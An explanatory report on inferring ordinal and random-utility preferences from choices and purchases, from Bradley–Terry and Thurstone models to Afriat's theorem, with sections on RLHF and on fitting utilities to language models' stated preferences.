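# Learning ordinal utility from choices, and why it fails for large or unbounded sets of options

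## What does it mean to learn a utility function from choices?

A utility function gives a number to each thing a person might choose, with higher numbers for the things the person prefers. Hardly anyone could write down these numbers for themselves, so economists look at what a person picked when other options were available and find numbers that fit those choices. They call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. The same logic applies whether the learner is an economist with a few dozen purchases or a computer program with millions of comparisons.

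Ines eats every working day at a canteen that can make five lunches: curry, pasta, soup, salad and fish pie. Each lunch is an object of choice, the thing she picks, as opposed to its ingredients or the pleasure she gets from it. The kitchen rarely makes all five at once. The lunches available on a given day form the menu, and all five form the catalogue, which is everything that could appear on a menu. A catalogue of n options allows 2ⁿ − 1 different menus, so five lunches allow 31, of which 26 offer Ines at least two lunches to choose from. If she puts a soup and two salads on one tray, she has chosen a bundle, a combination of goods with quantities. Bundles quickly make a catalogue large, because even with zero to three portions of each lunch there are 1,024 possible trays.

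### A ranking and its two conditions

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, the person ticks one of three boxes: I prefer the first, I prefer the second, or I find them equally desirable. Ines would face ten such questions. The form has no box for "much better", so her answers rank the options but don't record how strongly she prefers one to another.

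The answers must meet two conditions to count as a preference relation. Completeness means she has an answer for every pair. Transitivity means if she finds curry at least as good as pasta, and pasta at least as good as soup, she also finds curry at least as good as soup. Someone who takes curry over pasta, pasta over soup and soup over curry violates transitivity. No ranking from best to worst fits those three answers, and no three numbers can represent them, because the number for curry would have to be larger than itself.

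Real people's preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best and so has no need to rank the other four. The same entry presents a standard puzzle for transitivity, in which each of 1,000 cups of coffee in a row holds one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers one end of the row to the other.

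Osborne and Rubinstein also tested whether people's choices are transitive, using an online questionnaire that asks about all 36 pairs of nine holiday packages. Only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity. One weekend in Paris appeared twice, with its features in a different order, and a quarter of the participants gave answers that formed a violation among those two descriptions and a third package. The violations are less serious than the 15% suggests, because the median participant broke transitivity in only six of the 84 possible sets of three, and Osborne and Rubinstein themselves describe the questionnaire as long and exhausting. A ranking would describe most of these people slightly wrongly but could still be useful.

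### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose Ines meets both conditions and ranks the lunches, from best to worst, as curry, pasta, soup, salad, fish pie. We can then easily build a utility function by giving each lunch the number of lunches she ranks below it. Curry gets 4 and fish pie gets 0.

This works for any finite catalogue, and the proof is short. Suppose she prefers x to y. By transitivity, everything below y is also below x. In addition y is below x, and y is not below itself, so the count for x is higher by at least one. If instead she is indifferent between x and y, exactly the same options lie below both and the counts are equal. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these two cases. (On some infinite sets, no utility function exists even for a ranking that meets both conditions.)

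The counts are only one of many sets of numbers that would do. The last column below is another.

| Lunch | Number of lunches below it | Another utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 4 | 100 |
| Pasta | 3 | 7 |
| Soup | 2 | 6 |
| Salad | 1 | 0 |
| Fish pie | 0 | −40 |

Both columns lead to the same pick from all 31 menus. In general, if u is a utility function for some ranking and f is any increasing function, then w(x) = f(u(x)) is a utility function for the same ranking. Utility is called ordinal when it represents only the ranking. The gap of 93 between curry and pasta in the last column means nothing, and no choice from a menu of these lunches could confirm or refute it.

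In cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences also matter. A cardinal utility stays the same only under changes of the form a·u + b, where a is positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The distinction starts to matter when Ines has to weigh a gain against a loss. Suppose the canteen offers a sealed box that is equally likely to hold curry or fish pie, and she values the box by its average utility. The box is worth 2 by the first column, the same as soup, but 30 by the second, far more than soup. Her ranking of the five lunches doesn't determine which column is right, so a learner would have to watch her choose among such boxes to find out.

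A ranking is also not enough whenever one decision affects many occasions. A new caterer might give Ines curry instead of soup on Mondays and salad instead of pasta on Tuesdays. Whether she would welcome the change depends on how much better Monday gets and how much worse Tuesday gets, and her ranking doesn't include either amount. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for language models. An algorithm that has only ordinal comparisons between responses cannot systematically find the model people would most prefer, because the comparisons don't show how to weigh, for example, a corrected factual error on one prompt against a different improvement on another.

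### What the numbers attach to

In the table, "curry" and "pasta" are just labels, and we could replace them with A and B without losing anything. This is utility over the objects of choice themselves, which people easily confuse with two other things.

Utility can be defined over features, such as price, spiciness and portion size, or over the experiences or results that an object brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second with a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Which of them a person prefers depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture, so she cares about the result rather than the goods themselves. Economists have tried to describe how households turn goods into results with household production functions, but these functions are very hard to determine.

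Even when the result of a choice is simply a feeling, choices may be a poor guide to it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, how good or bad the experience feels. People make systematic errors when they remember past experiences, and these errors can lead them to prefer an option that is plainly worse. If Ines takes the curry every Thursday and regrets it every Thursday afternoon, a learner that sees only her choices will rank curry first, which correctly predicts what she will take next Thursday but not how she will feel afterward.

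Some people choose for reasons other than a feeling. De Blanc (2009) argues in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* that a utility function can depend on any property of the futures a person foresees, including how other people fare. A commenter on the post describes a choice between two pills. One cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died. The other lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well. The commenter expects people to choose the first pill, and most probably would, at least when they imagine the case.

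Utility over labels avoids all these questions, because it needs no theory of why Ines likes curry, but it also provides no way to rank a new lunch. Suppose the kitchen adds a sixth lunch, dumplings. Dumplings could go above all five existing lunches, below them all, in any of the four gaps between them, or level with any one of them. That makes eleven places, and the numbers for the other five lunches rule out none of them. A comment under *inferring utility functions*, a forum post about training a neural network for this job, recommends a "tabular" utility function for small problems, with one value for each option. Because such a table can represent every possible ranking, its filled rows can't be used to predict an empty one. A learner that uses features can guess where dumplings go, but only by assuming that lunches with similar features should get similar numbers.

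Options in the catalogue can also be mislabelled. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story by Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who chooses salmon over steak. The waiter then tells him that snails and frog's legs are also available. The diner detests both, but switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits his choices, since steak is first below salmon and then above it. He has a good reason to switch, though, because a kitchen that serves snails can probably cook steak well. If "steak from a doubtful kitchen" and "steak from a good kitchen" are separate options, his choices do fit a ranking. Someone has to decide which meals count as the same option before the learning starts, and the choices alone do not determine this.

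### Fitting past choices and predicting new ones

A utility function rationalises a set of choices if it agrees with every recorded choice. Dean (2015) points out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that a ranking in which every option ties for first place rationalises any behaviour, because whatever the person picks is one of the best. Osborne and Rubinstein rule this out by requiring the chosen option to be the only best one. With three options, only six of the 24 possible patterns of choice across all menus then fit a ranking. With the canteen's five lunches, only 120 of about 310 billion do.

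Those figures are for a learner that has seen a choice from every menu, which is rare. Suppose the learner has watched Ines on only two days. She chose curry over pasta on the first and soup over salad on the second. The two menus have no lunch in common, so any choices she made on those days would have been consistent with some ranking. Of the 120 rankings without ties, 30 agree with both choices. Half of those 30 place curry above soup and half place soup above curry, so although each fits the record perfectly, together they predict her choice between curry and soup no better than a coin toss.

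Prediction is a harder test, and the rest of this report uses it. A learner has learned Ines's utility function to the extent that it can predict her picks from menus it hasn't seen her choose from. The usual way to measure this is to hold back some of her choices, fit the function to the rest, and count how many of the held-back choices it predicts correctly.

The test does not require Ines to have any numbers in her head. Suppose she walks along the counter from left to right and takes the first lunch that seems good enough, or the last one if none does. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that choices made by this rule fit a ranking, provided the order of the options stays fixed. A learner could therefore predict her choices very well for months and still be wrong about how she decides. If the kitchen then rearranged the counter, the predictions could fail, although the function would still fit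 all her earlier choices. Dean similarly argues that a customer who buys a bottle in a big wine shop has almost certainly not looked at every bottle, so the purchase does not show that this one is her favourite. For Dean, "she chose it, so she prefers it" follows from a model of behaviour that may be false.

### From Samuelson to AI alignment

In the nineteenth century most economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the 1900s that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, so social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" by defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far, and most now seem to treat a preference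 as a ranking in the mind. They still infer preferences from choices.

Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, adopted the same method because nobody can write a formula for a good reply to an arbitrary question. Most people can, however, read two replies and say which they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many such comparisons, train a neural network called a reward model to score replies in agreement with them, and adjust the AI system so that its replies score highly. Direct preference optimisation uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from observed behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that all three assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well.

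Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how far this assumption has spread. They started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two annotators read each one. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described "values". Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers and principles in 9%, and 87% used utility maximisation explicitly or implicitly.

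The exact percentages deserve some caution. All four starting papers are about training AI systems on human feedback or preferences, so papers that cite them will rely on preferences more than alignment research as a whole does. Annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined value at all, so the 79% is the less reliable figure. Smart and colleagues do not claim that the sample is complete, and they concede that utility maximisation is unsurprisingly frequent because it is built into learning from human feedback. Their main complaint is that binary choices are too limited to represent human values. That complaint would hold even if a learned utility function predicted every choice correctly. Whether it can do so is a separate, empirical question.

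## How is a ranking worked out from choices among a fixed set of options?

Suppose Ines never makes a mistake and the learner can decide which two lunches the kitchen offers each day. Five lunches form ten pairs, so ten days are enough to find her ranking. The learner can finish sooner by relying on transitivity. Once Ines has chosen curry over soup and soup over salad, the learner doesn't need to offer her curry against salad.

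### Sorting with error-free choices

If we ignore ties, five options have 5! = 120 possible rankings. Each question splits the remaining rankings into two groups, and the answer rules out one of them. In the worst case the larger group remains, so an answer can't be relied on to remove more than half. Six answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 rankings, which is too few, and seven can distinguish up to 128. In general, sorting n options takes at least log₂(n!) answers in the worst case, which is about 6.9 for five options.

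Seven answers are also enough if the learner picks the pairs well. It first offers two separate pairs, then the two winners against each other, which gives a chain of three lunches. It then places the fifth lunch by offering it against the middle of the chain and then against one end. It places the remaining lunch in the same way.

| Day | Menu | Ines takes | Rankings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
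| 1 | Curry, pasta | Curry | 60 |
| 2 | Soup, salad | Soup | 30 |
| 3 | Curry, soup | Curry | 15 |
| 4 | Fish pie, soup | Soup | 8 |
| 5 | Fish pie, salad | Salad | 4 |
| 6 | Pasta, salad | Pasta | 2 |
| 7 | Pasta, soup | Pasta | 1 |

A learner could need only four answers if it happened to offer just the pairs that are neighbours in her ranking (curry and pasta, pasta and soup, soup and salad, salad and fish pie), because transitivity would supply the other six. All four pairs are necessary, since swapping two neighbours changes no other comparison. A learner that can't set the menus, such as an economist working from receipts, may therefore wait a long time for two neighbours to be offered together.

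The learner can work out the ranking from fewer choices by offering larger menus. It could offer all five lunches, take her choice off the menu the next day, and continue until she has chosen between the last two. Four choices then always give the full ranking, because a choice from five options can divide the possible rankings into five groups instead of two.

### When the choices form a cycle

Suppose Ines is in a hurry on day 3 and takes soup instead of curry. Using the same method, the learner finishes after seven answers with the ranking soup, curry, pasta, salad, fish pie. This one slip has moved soup from third place to first. The learner can't detect the mistake, because it assumes transitivity to save questions and so never offers pasta against soup, a choice that would have tested that assumption.

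Asking about all ten pairs would reveal the problem. Ines takes pasta over soup, and the record now contains a cycle: soup over curry, curry over pasta, pasta over soup. No ranking fits all ten answers, so the learner looks for the closest one, which is usually the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. A computer can simply check all 120. Three of them tie, with one contradicted answer each:

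- curry, pasta, soup, salad, fish pie
- pasta, soup, curry, salad, fish pie
- soup, curry, pasta, salad, fish pie

The ten answers give no reason to prefer one of these over the others. The learner can offer the three pairs in the cycle again, or it can count wins, which ties curry, pasta and soup at three each. For long lists, counting wins is also much quicker than finding the ranking with the fewest contradicted answers. A comment under *inferring utility functions* points out that finding that ranking is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. This holds even when the person has compared every pair.

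### Treating slips as noise

Counting contradictions treats every answer as equally reliable, but Ines is more likely to pick the lunch she likes less when she likes both about equally than when one is her favourite and she hates the other. A random utility model accounts for this. Each lunch has a fixed utility u, and each day the model adds a random amount ε to it for her mood, the weather, last night's dinner and anything else the learner can't observe. Ines takes the lunch with the higher total.

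To turn this into probabilities, the learner has to assume a distribution for the random amounts. As Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, explains, the Bradley–Terry model follows from independent amounts with an extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The derivation is short. Let d be the utility of A minus the utility of B. Ines takes A if B's random amount is less than d plus A's random amount. If A's amount is x, this has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). We average over all values of x, weighting each by its density exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)), and substitute t = exp(−x):

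P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·(1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Solving for d gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), so the log odds of choosing A equal the utility gap. She takes A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

The learner then estimates the utilities from the record. For any proposed utilities, it can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that Ines would have made exactly the recorded choices. If she took A over B on w of n days, that pair contributes a factor of P^w · (1 − P)^(n − w), and the likelihood is the product of these factors over all pairs. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the utilities that maximize the likelihood.

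The derivative of the log likelihood with respect to one lunch's utility is the number of times Ines took that lunch minus the number of times expected under the current utilities. So the learner can start every utility at zero, raise the utilities of lunches she took more often than expected, lower those of lunches she took less often, and repeat until the two numbers match for each lunch. Any local maximum of the log likelihood is also a global maximum, so the starting point doesn't matter. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the predicted choices, so the learner fixes one lunch's utility at zero.

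Suppose Ines takes curry over pasta on 8 days out of 10, and pasta over soup on 7 days out of 10. The utility gap between curry and pasta is ln(8/2) = ln 4 = 1.39, and the gap between pasta and soup is ln(7/3) = 0.85. With soup at 0, pasta is at 0.85 and curry at 2.23. Ines has never had to choose between curry and soup, but the model predicts odds of 4 × 7/3 = 28 to 3, so she should take curry about 90% of the time. This prediction is imprecise because the samples are small. For 8 choices out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 94%.

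With the same numbers, if the kitchen offers each of these three pairs once, her choices have about an 11% chance of forming a cycle, even though her utilities never change. Some of the violations that Osborne and Rubinstein found among their holiday packages could therefore be noise, since each participant answered each question only once.

Repeated choices can help distinguish a real cycle from noise. Suppose Ines takes curry over pasta, pasta over soup and soup over curry, each on 7 days out of 10. Every lunch has won 10 of its 20 contests, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for each pair. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and enough days of choices would reveal this error. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes other departures from a single ranking that are not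 random error. A person may be unable to tell two similar options apart, or may be trying to satisfy several conflicting utilities at once. A learner can also drop utilities and fit a function that takes two options and predicts the winner. Such a function can represent a cycle, but it needs a lot of data to learn regularities, such as transitivity, that are built into a utility function.

### Where the spacing comes from

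The differences between the Bradley–Terry utilities above are meaningful, even though the learner has seen only which lunch Ines took. The extra information comes partly from how often she contradicts herself and partly from the assumed shape of the noise.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who studied food preferences in the 1920s, assumed normally distributed noise. The probability of choosing A is then Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The unit of utility is the standard deviation of the difference between the two random amounts. For the same 20 choices, the gap between curry and pasta is 0.84 and the gap between pasta and soup is 0.52. These gaps add up to 1.37, so Ines should take curry over soup about 91% of the time. A third learner might assume that the probability rises in a straight line with the gap, up to 100%.

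| Assumed noise in the difference | Curry minus pasta | Pasta minus soup | First gap divided by second | Predicted choice of curry over soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1.39 | 0.85 | 1.64 | 90% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 1.60 | 91% |
| Uniform (straight line) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 100% |

All three put the lunches in the same order but space them differently. The ratio of the gaps changes too, so the difference isn't just one of units. If Ines sometimes chose soup over curry, watching her choose between them would soon show that the straight line is wrong. Telling Bradley–Terry from Thurstone with reasonable confidence would take nearly 3,000 choices between curry and soup, or more than ten years of working days.

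The method measures the strength of a preference worst when the preference is clearest, because perfectly consistent choices don't determine how far apart the utilities are. If Ines chooses curry over fish pie on ten days out of ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two dishes' utilities grows, so no finite gap is best. Learners usually deal with this by penalising very large utilities, but the estimated gap then depends on the penalty.

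Even where the gaps are finite, they measure how reliably Ines picks one lunch over another, which may not be how much more she likes it. She might take curry over pasta every time because curry is very slightly better and she pays close attention. The sealed boxes from the previous section would test how much she prefers one lunch more directly, because there a gain has to outweigh a loss. The time she takes to choose may also be evidence. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, note that fast responses indicate strong preferences and slow ones indicate hesitation.

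### Menus with more than two options

The extreme-value assumption is more practical than the normal one because it gives an equally simple formula for larger menus. The probability of choosing an option is exp(u) for that option, divided by the sum of exp(u) over everything on the menu. Economists call this the logit model. It is also known as Luce's choice rule, after the psychologist Duncan Luce. With normal noise there is no such formula, so learners usually estimate the probabilities by simulation.

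In the example, the values of exp(u) for curry, pasta and soup are in the ratio 28 : 7 : 3. If the kitchen offers all three, Ines should take curry 74% of the time, pasta 18% and soup 8%. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to complete rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, each made from the options not yet ranked. The probability that she ranks them curry, pasta, soup on a given day is the probability that she chooses curry from all three (28/38) times the probability that she chooses pasta from the remaining two (7/10), or about 52%. The learner fits utilities to rankings or to choices from large menus as before, by maximising the likelihood.

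The formula keeps the odds between curry and pasta at 4 to 1 whatever else is on the menu. Choices from different menus can therefore all be used to estimate the same utilities, but the assumption of constant odds fails when the kitchen adds a near-duplicate of one of the lunches.

### How people infer each other's preferences

People often infer each other's preferences from their choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether a logit model describes how people do this. They made 47 cards, each showing one to five bags of sweets and which bag someone had taken. The chosen bag always contained a particular sweet, X. Forty-three students sorted the cards from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the chooser liked X. Another 42 sorted the same choices with electric shocks instead of sweets, and judged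 how well the chooser could tolerate shock X.

In the model, a bag's utility is the sum of the utilities of its sweets. A probability distribution describes what the chooser might like, and each choice updates it by Bayes' rule. In a simplified example, each sweet has a utility of either 1 or 2, and the expected utility of X is 1.40 before any choice. If someone takes X over A, it rises to 1.51. If they take X when A and B are also offered in separate bags, it rises to 1.56. If they take a bag with X and A over a bag with only B, it rises only to 1.45, because they may have wanted A or simply more sweets.

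The model's order of the cards matched the students' average order almost perfectly for sweets, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and well for shocks, with 0.90, although Jern and colleagues had not fitted the model to the students' answers. When they assumed normal noise instead, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.90. With a rule that makes choice probabilities a linear function of utility, they were 0.96 for sweets but only 0.71 for shocks. So the exact shape of the noise made little difference to the order in most cases, as with Ines.

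The main rival theory is that people use surface features of a choice, such as how many sweets the chooser gave up. A regression on ten such features averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks on held-back cards. This test was somewhat unfair to the theory because the regression was fitted to few cards. A version designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, and the shocks score was nearly as good as the logit model's.

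People also differed in ways the averages don't show, especially for shocks, where a single feature described 21 of the 39 remaining participants better than the model did. An earlier paper on the same data, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, grouped participants by how similarly they had sorted the cards. Of the 41 people in the sweets analysis, 33 fell into one group. The people who judged shocks split into four smaller groups, and ten didn't fit any of them.

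A second experiment, with 160 online participants, tested a case where two rules of thumb conflict. One person takes a bag with X and A and gives up two bags with two sweets each. Another takes X alone and gives up two bags with one sweet each. The first person gave up more, but the second is more clearly after X. The logit model infers a slightly stronger preference for X from the second person's choice, and so did the participants.

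The third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose with noise. If choosers always take the best bag, an observer learns nothing new from seeing someone repeat a choice. Thirty online participants nevertheless judged repeated choices to be stronger evidence of a liking for X. Their judgments agreed with the noisy model in all eight comparisons.

These experiments show that people's inferences resemble those of a logit model, but not that the inferences are correct. The choosers were hypothetical, so nobody could check whether they liked X. *The Child as Econometrician* uses the same kind of model to explain how young children learn what others like and generalise those preferences to new objects.

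### Fitting utilities to language models' choices

Researchers also use random utility models to study the preferences of AI systems. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study of a fixed list. It presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which of the two implied states of the world it would prefer. These preferences are stated rather than revealed, because the model's answers don't bring about the events.

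The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues by default sampled about 9,000 of them, or 7%, and asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly picked new pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and few comparisons so far, and refitted the utilities. Like the seven-day method for Ines, this avoids questions whose answers the learner can already predict.

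They used a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean μ and its own amount of noise σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted the choice in 92.0% of held-back pairs. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same kind of utilities to random answers, the figure was 50.3%. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

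This is strong evidence that a single ranking describes most of these answers. But the held-back pairs came from the same 500 outcomes, so the test measures how well the utilities predict other choices among those outcomes, but not whether they extend to new ones.

The result also depends on how we interpret answers that seem to ignore the options' content. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as expressing indifference, and they average over both orders to record it as a 50–50 split. Averaging clearly improved predictions on held-back pairs, which supports their interpretation. But it would have the same effect if the model had ignored the outcomes in those cases, and a learner given only the averages couldn't distinguish this from indifference.

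Mazeika and colleagues also used the spacing of the utilities. They asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether a lottery's utility equalled the average utility of its prizes. The match was closer in more capable models. This check is useful because, like Ines's sealed boxes, it provides evidence about spacing that doesn't come from the assumed noise alone.

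Much of the later criticism concerns whether the rankings are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied surveys that measure how closely language models match different cultures. They argue that such studies often don't check whether a result comes from the model or from the design of the test. *Utility Engineering* does include many such checks. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed very similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or put long software logs before the questions.

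These changes all leave the model's role the same, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which a model is deployed reshapes its preferences. If so, the 500 utilities describe a model in one setting, and a learner would need a separate ranking for each role the model plays. Researchers still use the method for narrower questions. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to language models' choices between films, because combining many noisy comparisons gives a more reliable ranking than asking for ratings directly. It acknowledges that changing the order of options can make answers less consistent.

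Another objection is that a ranking of stated preferences may have little influence on what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some influence on open-ended answers. Asked questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In a harder test, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated a utility ranking for each of seven language models, then gave each model writing and translation tasks in which good or bad consequences from its own ranking were at stake. Judges who didn't know which consequence was attached found no reliable difference in the quality of the work, although other cues in the prompt did affect quality.

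## How is utility worked out from what people buy at given prices?

On Saturdays Ines cooks at home and buys only rice and lentils. One week rice costs €1 a kilo and lentils €2, and she spends €10 on 2 kilos of rice and 4 kilos of lentils. The same €10 would have paid for 10 kilos of rice, 5 kilos of lentils or any mixture in between, so we can compare her bundle with infinitely many others from this one purchase, whereas one choice at the canteen gave at most four comparisons.

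### What a purchase reveals

We can write bundles and prices in the order rice, lentils, so Ines bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). Let xᵢ be the bundle she bought on occasion i and pᵢ the prices that day. The cost of any other bundle xⱼ at those prices is pᵢ·xⱼ, which means each quantity times its price, added up. Her purchase reveals that xᵢ is at least as good for her as every bundle that cost no more, that is, every xⱼ with

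pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ.

If xⱼ cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because she could have taken xⱼ and spent the change on a little more of something. This step assumes she always wants more of at least one good. That assumption also rules out the useless ranking in which everything ties. The method also assumes her tastes stay the same from one Saturday to the next.

By transitivity, purchases can also form a chain from x₁ through x₂ to x₃, even if x₃ was too expensive on the day she bought x₁. Write xᵢ R xⱼ when a purchase or a chain of purchases leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the condition

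if xᵢ R xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

In words, if her purchases show that xᵢ is at least as good as xⱼ, then xᵢ can't have been cheaper than xⱼ on the day she bought xⱼ.

Now suppose the prices swap the following week, to (2, 1), and Ines buys (4, 2).

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | €10 | €8 |
| (4, 2) | €8 | €10 |

In the first week she paid €10 for (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost €8, so she strictly prefers (2, 4). In the second week she paid €10 for (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost €8, so she strictly prefers (4, 2). The two purchases violate GARP, and no utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both.

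If we swap the purchases, the contradiction disappears. Ines now buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), spending €8 each time. The other bundle would have cost €10 each time, so neither purchase shows which bundle she prefers.

With two goods, checking purchases in pairs is enough, but with three or more, a contradiction may appear only across a longer chain of purchases. Suppose Ines buys one sack a week. She buys rice at €5 when lentils cost €4 and beans €6, then lentils at €5 when beans cost €4 and rice €6, then beans at €5 when rice costs €4 and lentils €6. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they rank rice above lentils, lentils above beans and beans above rice.

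### Building the utility function

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is all that utility maximisation requires of a finite record of purchases. By Afriat's theorem, the following three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uᵢ, and positive numbers λᵢ, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ·pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of purchases.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases. (Concave means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities.)

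In the inequalities, Uᵢ is the utility of bundle xᵢ and λⱼ is the utility of one more euro on occasion j. Each inequality limits how much better xᵢ can be than xⱼ. When Ines bought xⱼ, xᵢ would have cost her pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) more, and it can't be better by more than that money was worth to her then.

In the contradictory case, each time she bought one bundle, the other would have cost €2 less. The inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no numbers satisfy both.

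Here is the construction for the consistent purchases, x₁ = (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and x₂ = (2, 4) at prices (2, 1).

1. Each bundle would have cost €2 more than the one she bought, so the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ + 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 2λ₂.
2. Many numbers satisfy them. The simplest choice is U₁ = U₂ = 8 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.
3. Each purchase now gives a ceiling on the utility of any bundle of r kilos of rice and l kilos of lentils. The first ceiling is 8 + (r + 2l − 8) = r + 2l. The second is 8 + (2r + l − 8) = 2r + l.
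4. The utility of a bundle is the lower of its two ceilings: u(r, l) = min(r + 2l, 2r + l).

Both bundles get a utility of 8. At prices (1, 2), any bundle that costs €8 or less has r + 2l ≤ 8, so its utility can't exceed 8. This means nothing she could afford was better than (4, 2). The same argument works for (2, 4) in the other week. Each further purchase adds another ceiling, and a computer can find the numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ by linear programming.

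This function ranks mixtures higher, assigning 9 to three kilos of each and only 6 to six kilos of rice, but the data don't show that Ines likes mixtures. Afriat's theorem implies that if any increasing utility function fits a set of purchases from ordinary budgets, a concave one fits too, so such purchases can never rule out a taste for mixtures.

Her purchases also don't determine how she ranks the two bundles. If we choose U₁ = 9 and U₂ = 8, the same steps give min(r + 2l + 1, 2r + l), which ranks (4, 2) first. If we choose U₁ = 8 and U₂ = 9 instead, (2, 4) ranks first. All three functions fit her purchases. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, the theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the data, but not that the data identify the buyer's preferences.

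### How much the data leave open

A learner predicting Ines's next purchase therefore shouldn't rely on one fitted function. In 1982 the economist Hal Varian proposed using all the functions that fit. The learner adds each bundle Ines might buy at the new prices to her record, one at a time, and keeps the bundle if the record still satisfies GARP. This rules out the bundles that would contradict her earlier purchases, and some utility function fits the whole record with any bundle that remains.

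Suppose rice and lentils now both cost €1 and Ines has €6. Both earlier bundles would cost her exactly €6, so whatever she buys is at least as good as each of them. If she bought more than 4 kilos of rice, her new bundle would have cost less than €8 at prices (1, 2), when she chose (4, 2) instead. That would make (4, 2) strictly better than the new bundle, which contradicts the new bundle being at least as good. By the same argument, she can't buy less than 2 kilos of rice. So she buys between 2 and 4 kilos, and the learner has ruled out two thirds of her budget line.

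This is close to the best case, as other budgets at the same prices show.

| Ines's budget at prices (1, 1) | Kilos of rice consistent with her record | Share of the budget line |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | 0 to 5 | 100% |
| €6 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| €7 | More than 1 and less than 6 | 71% |
| €8 | More than 0 and less than 8 | Everything but the two ends |

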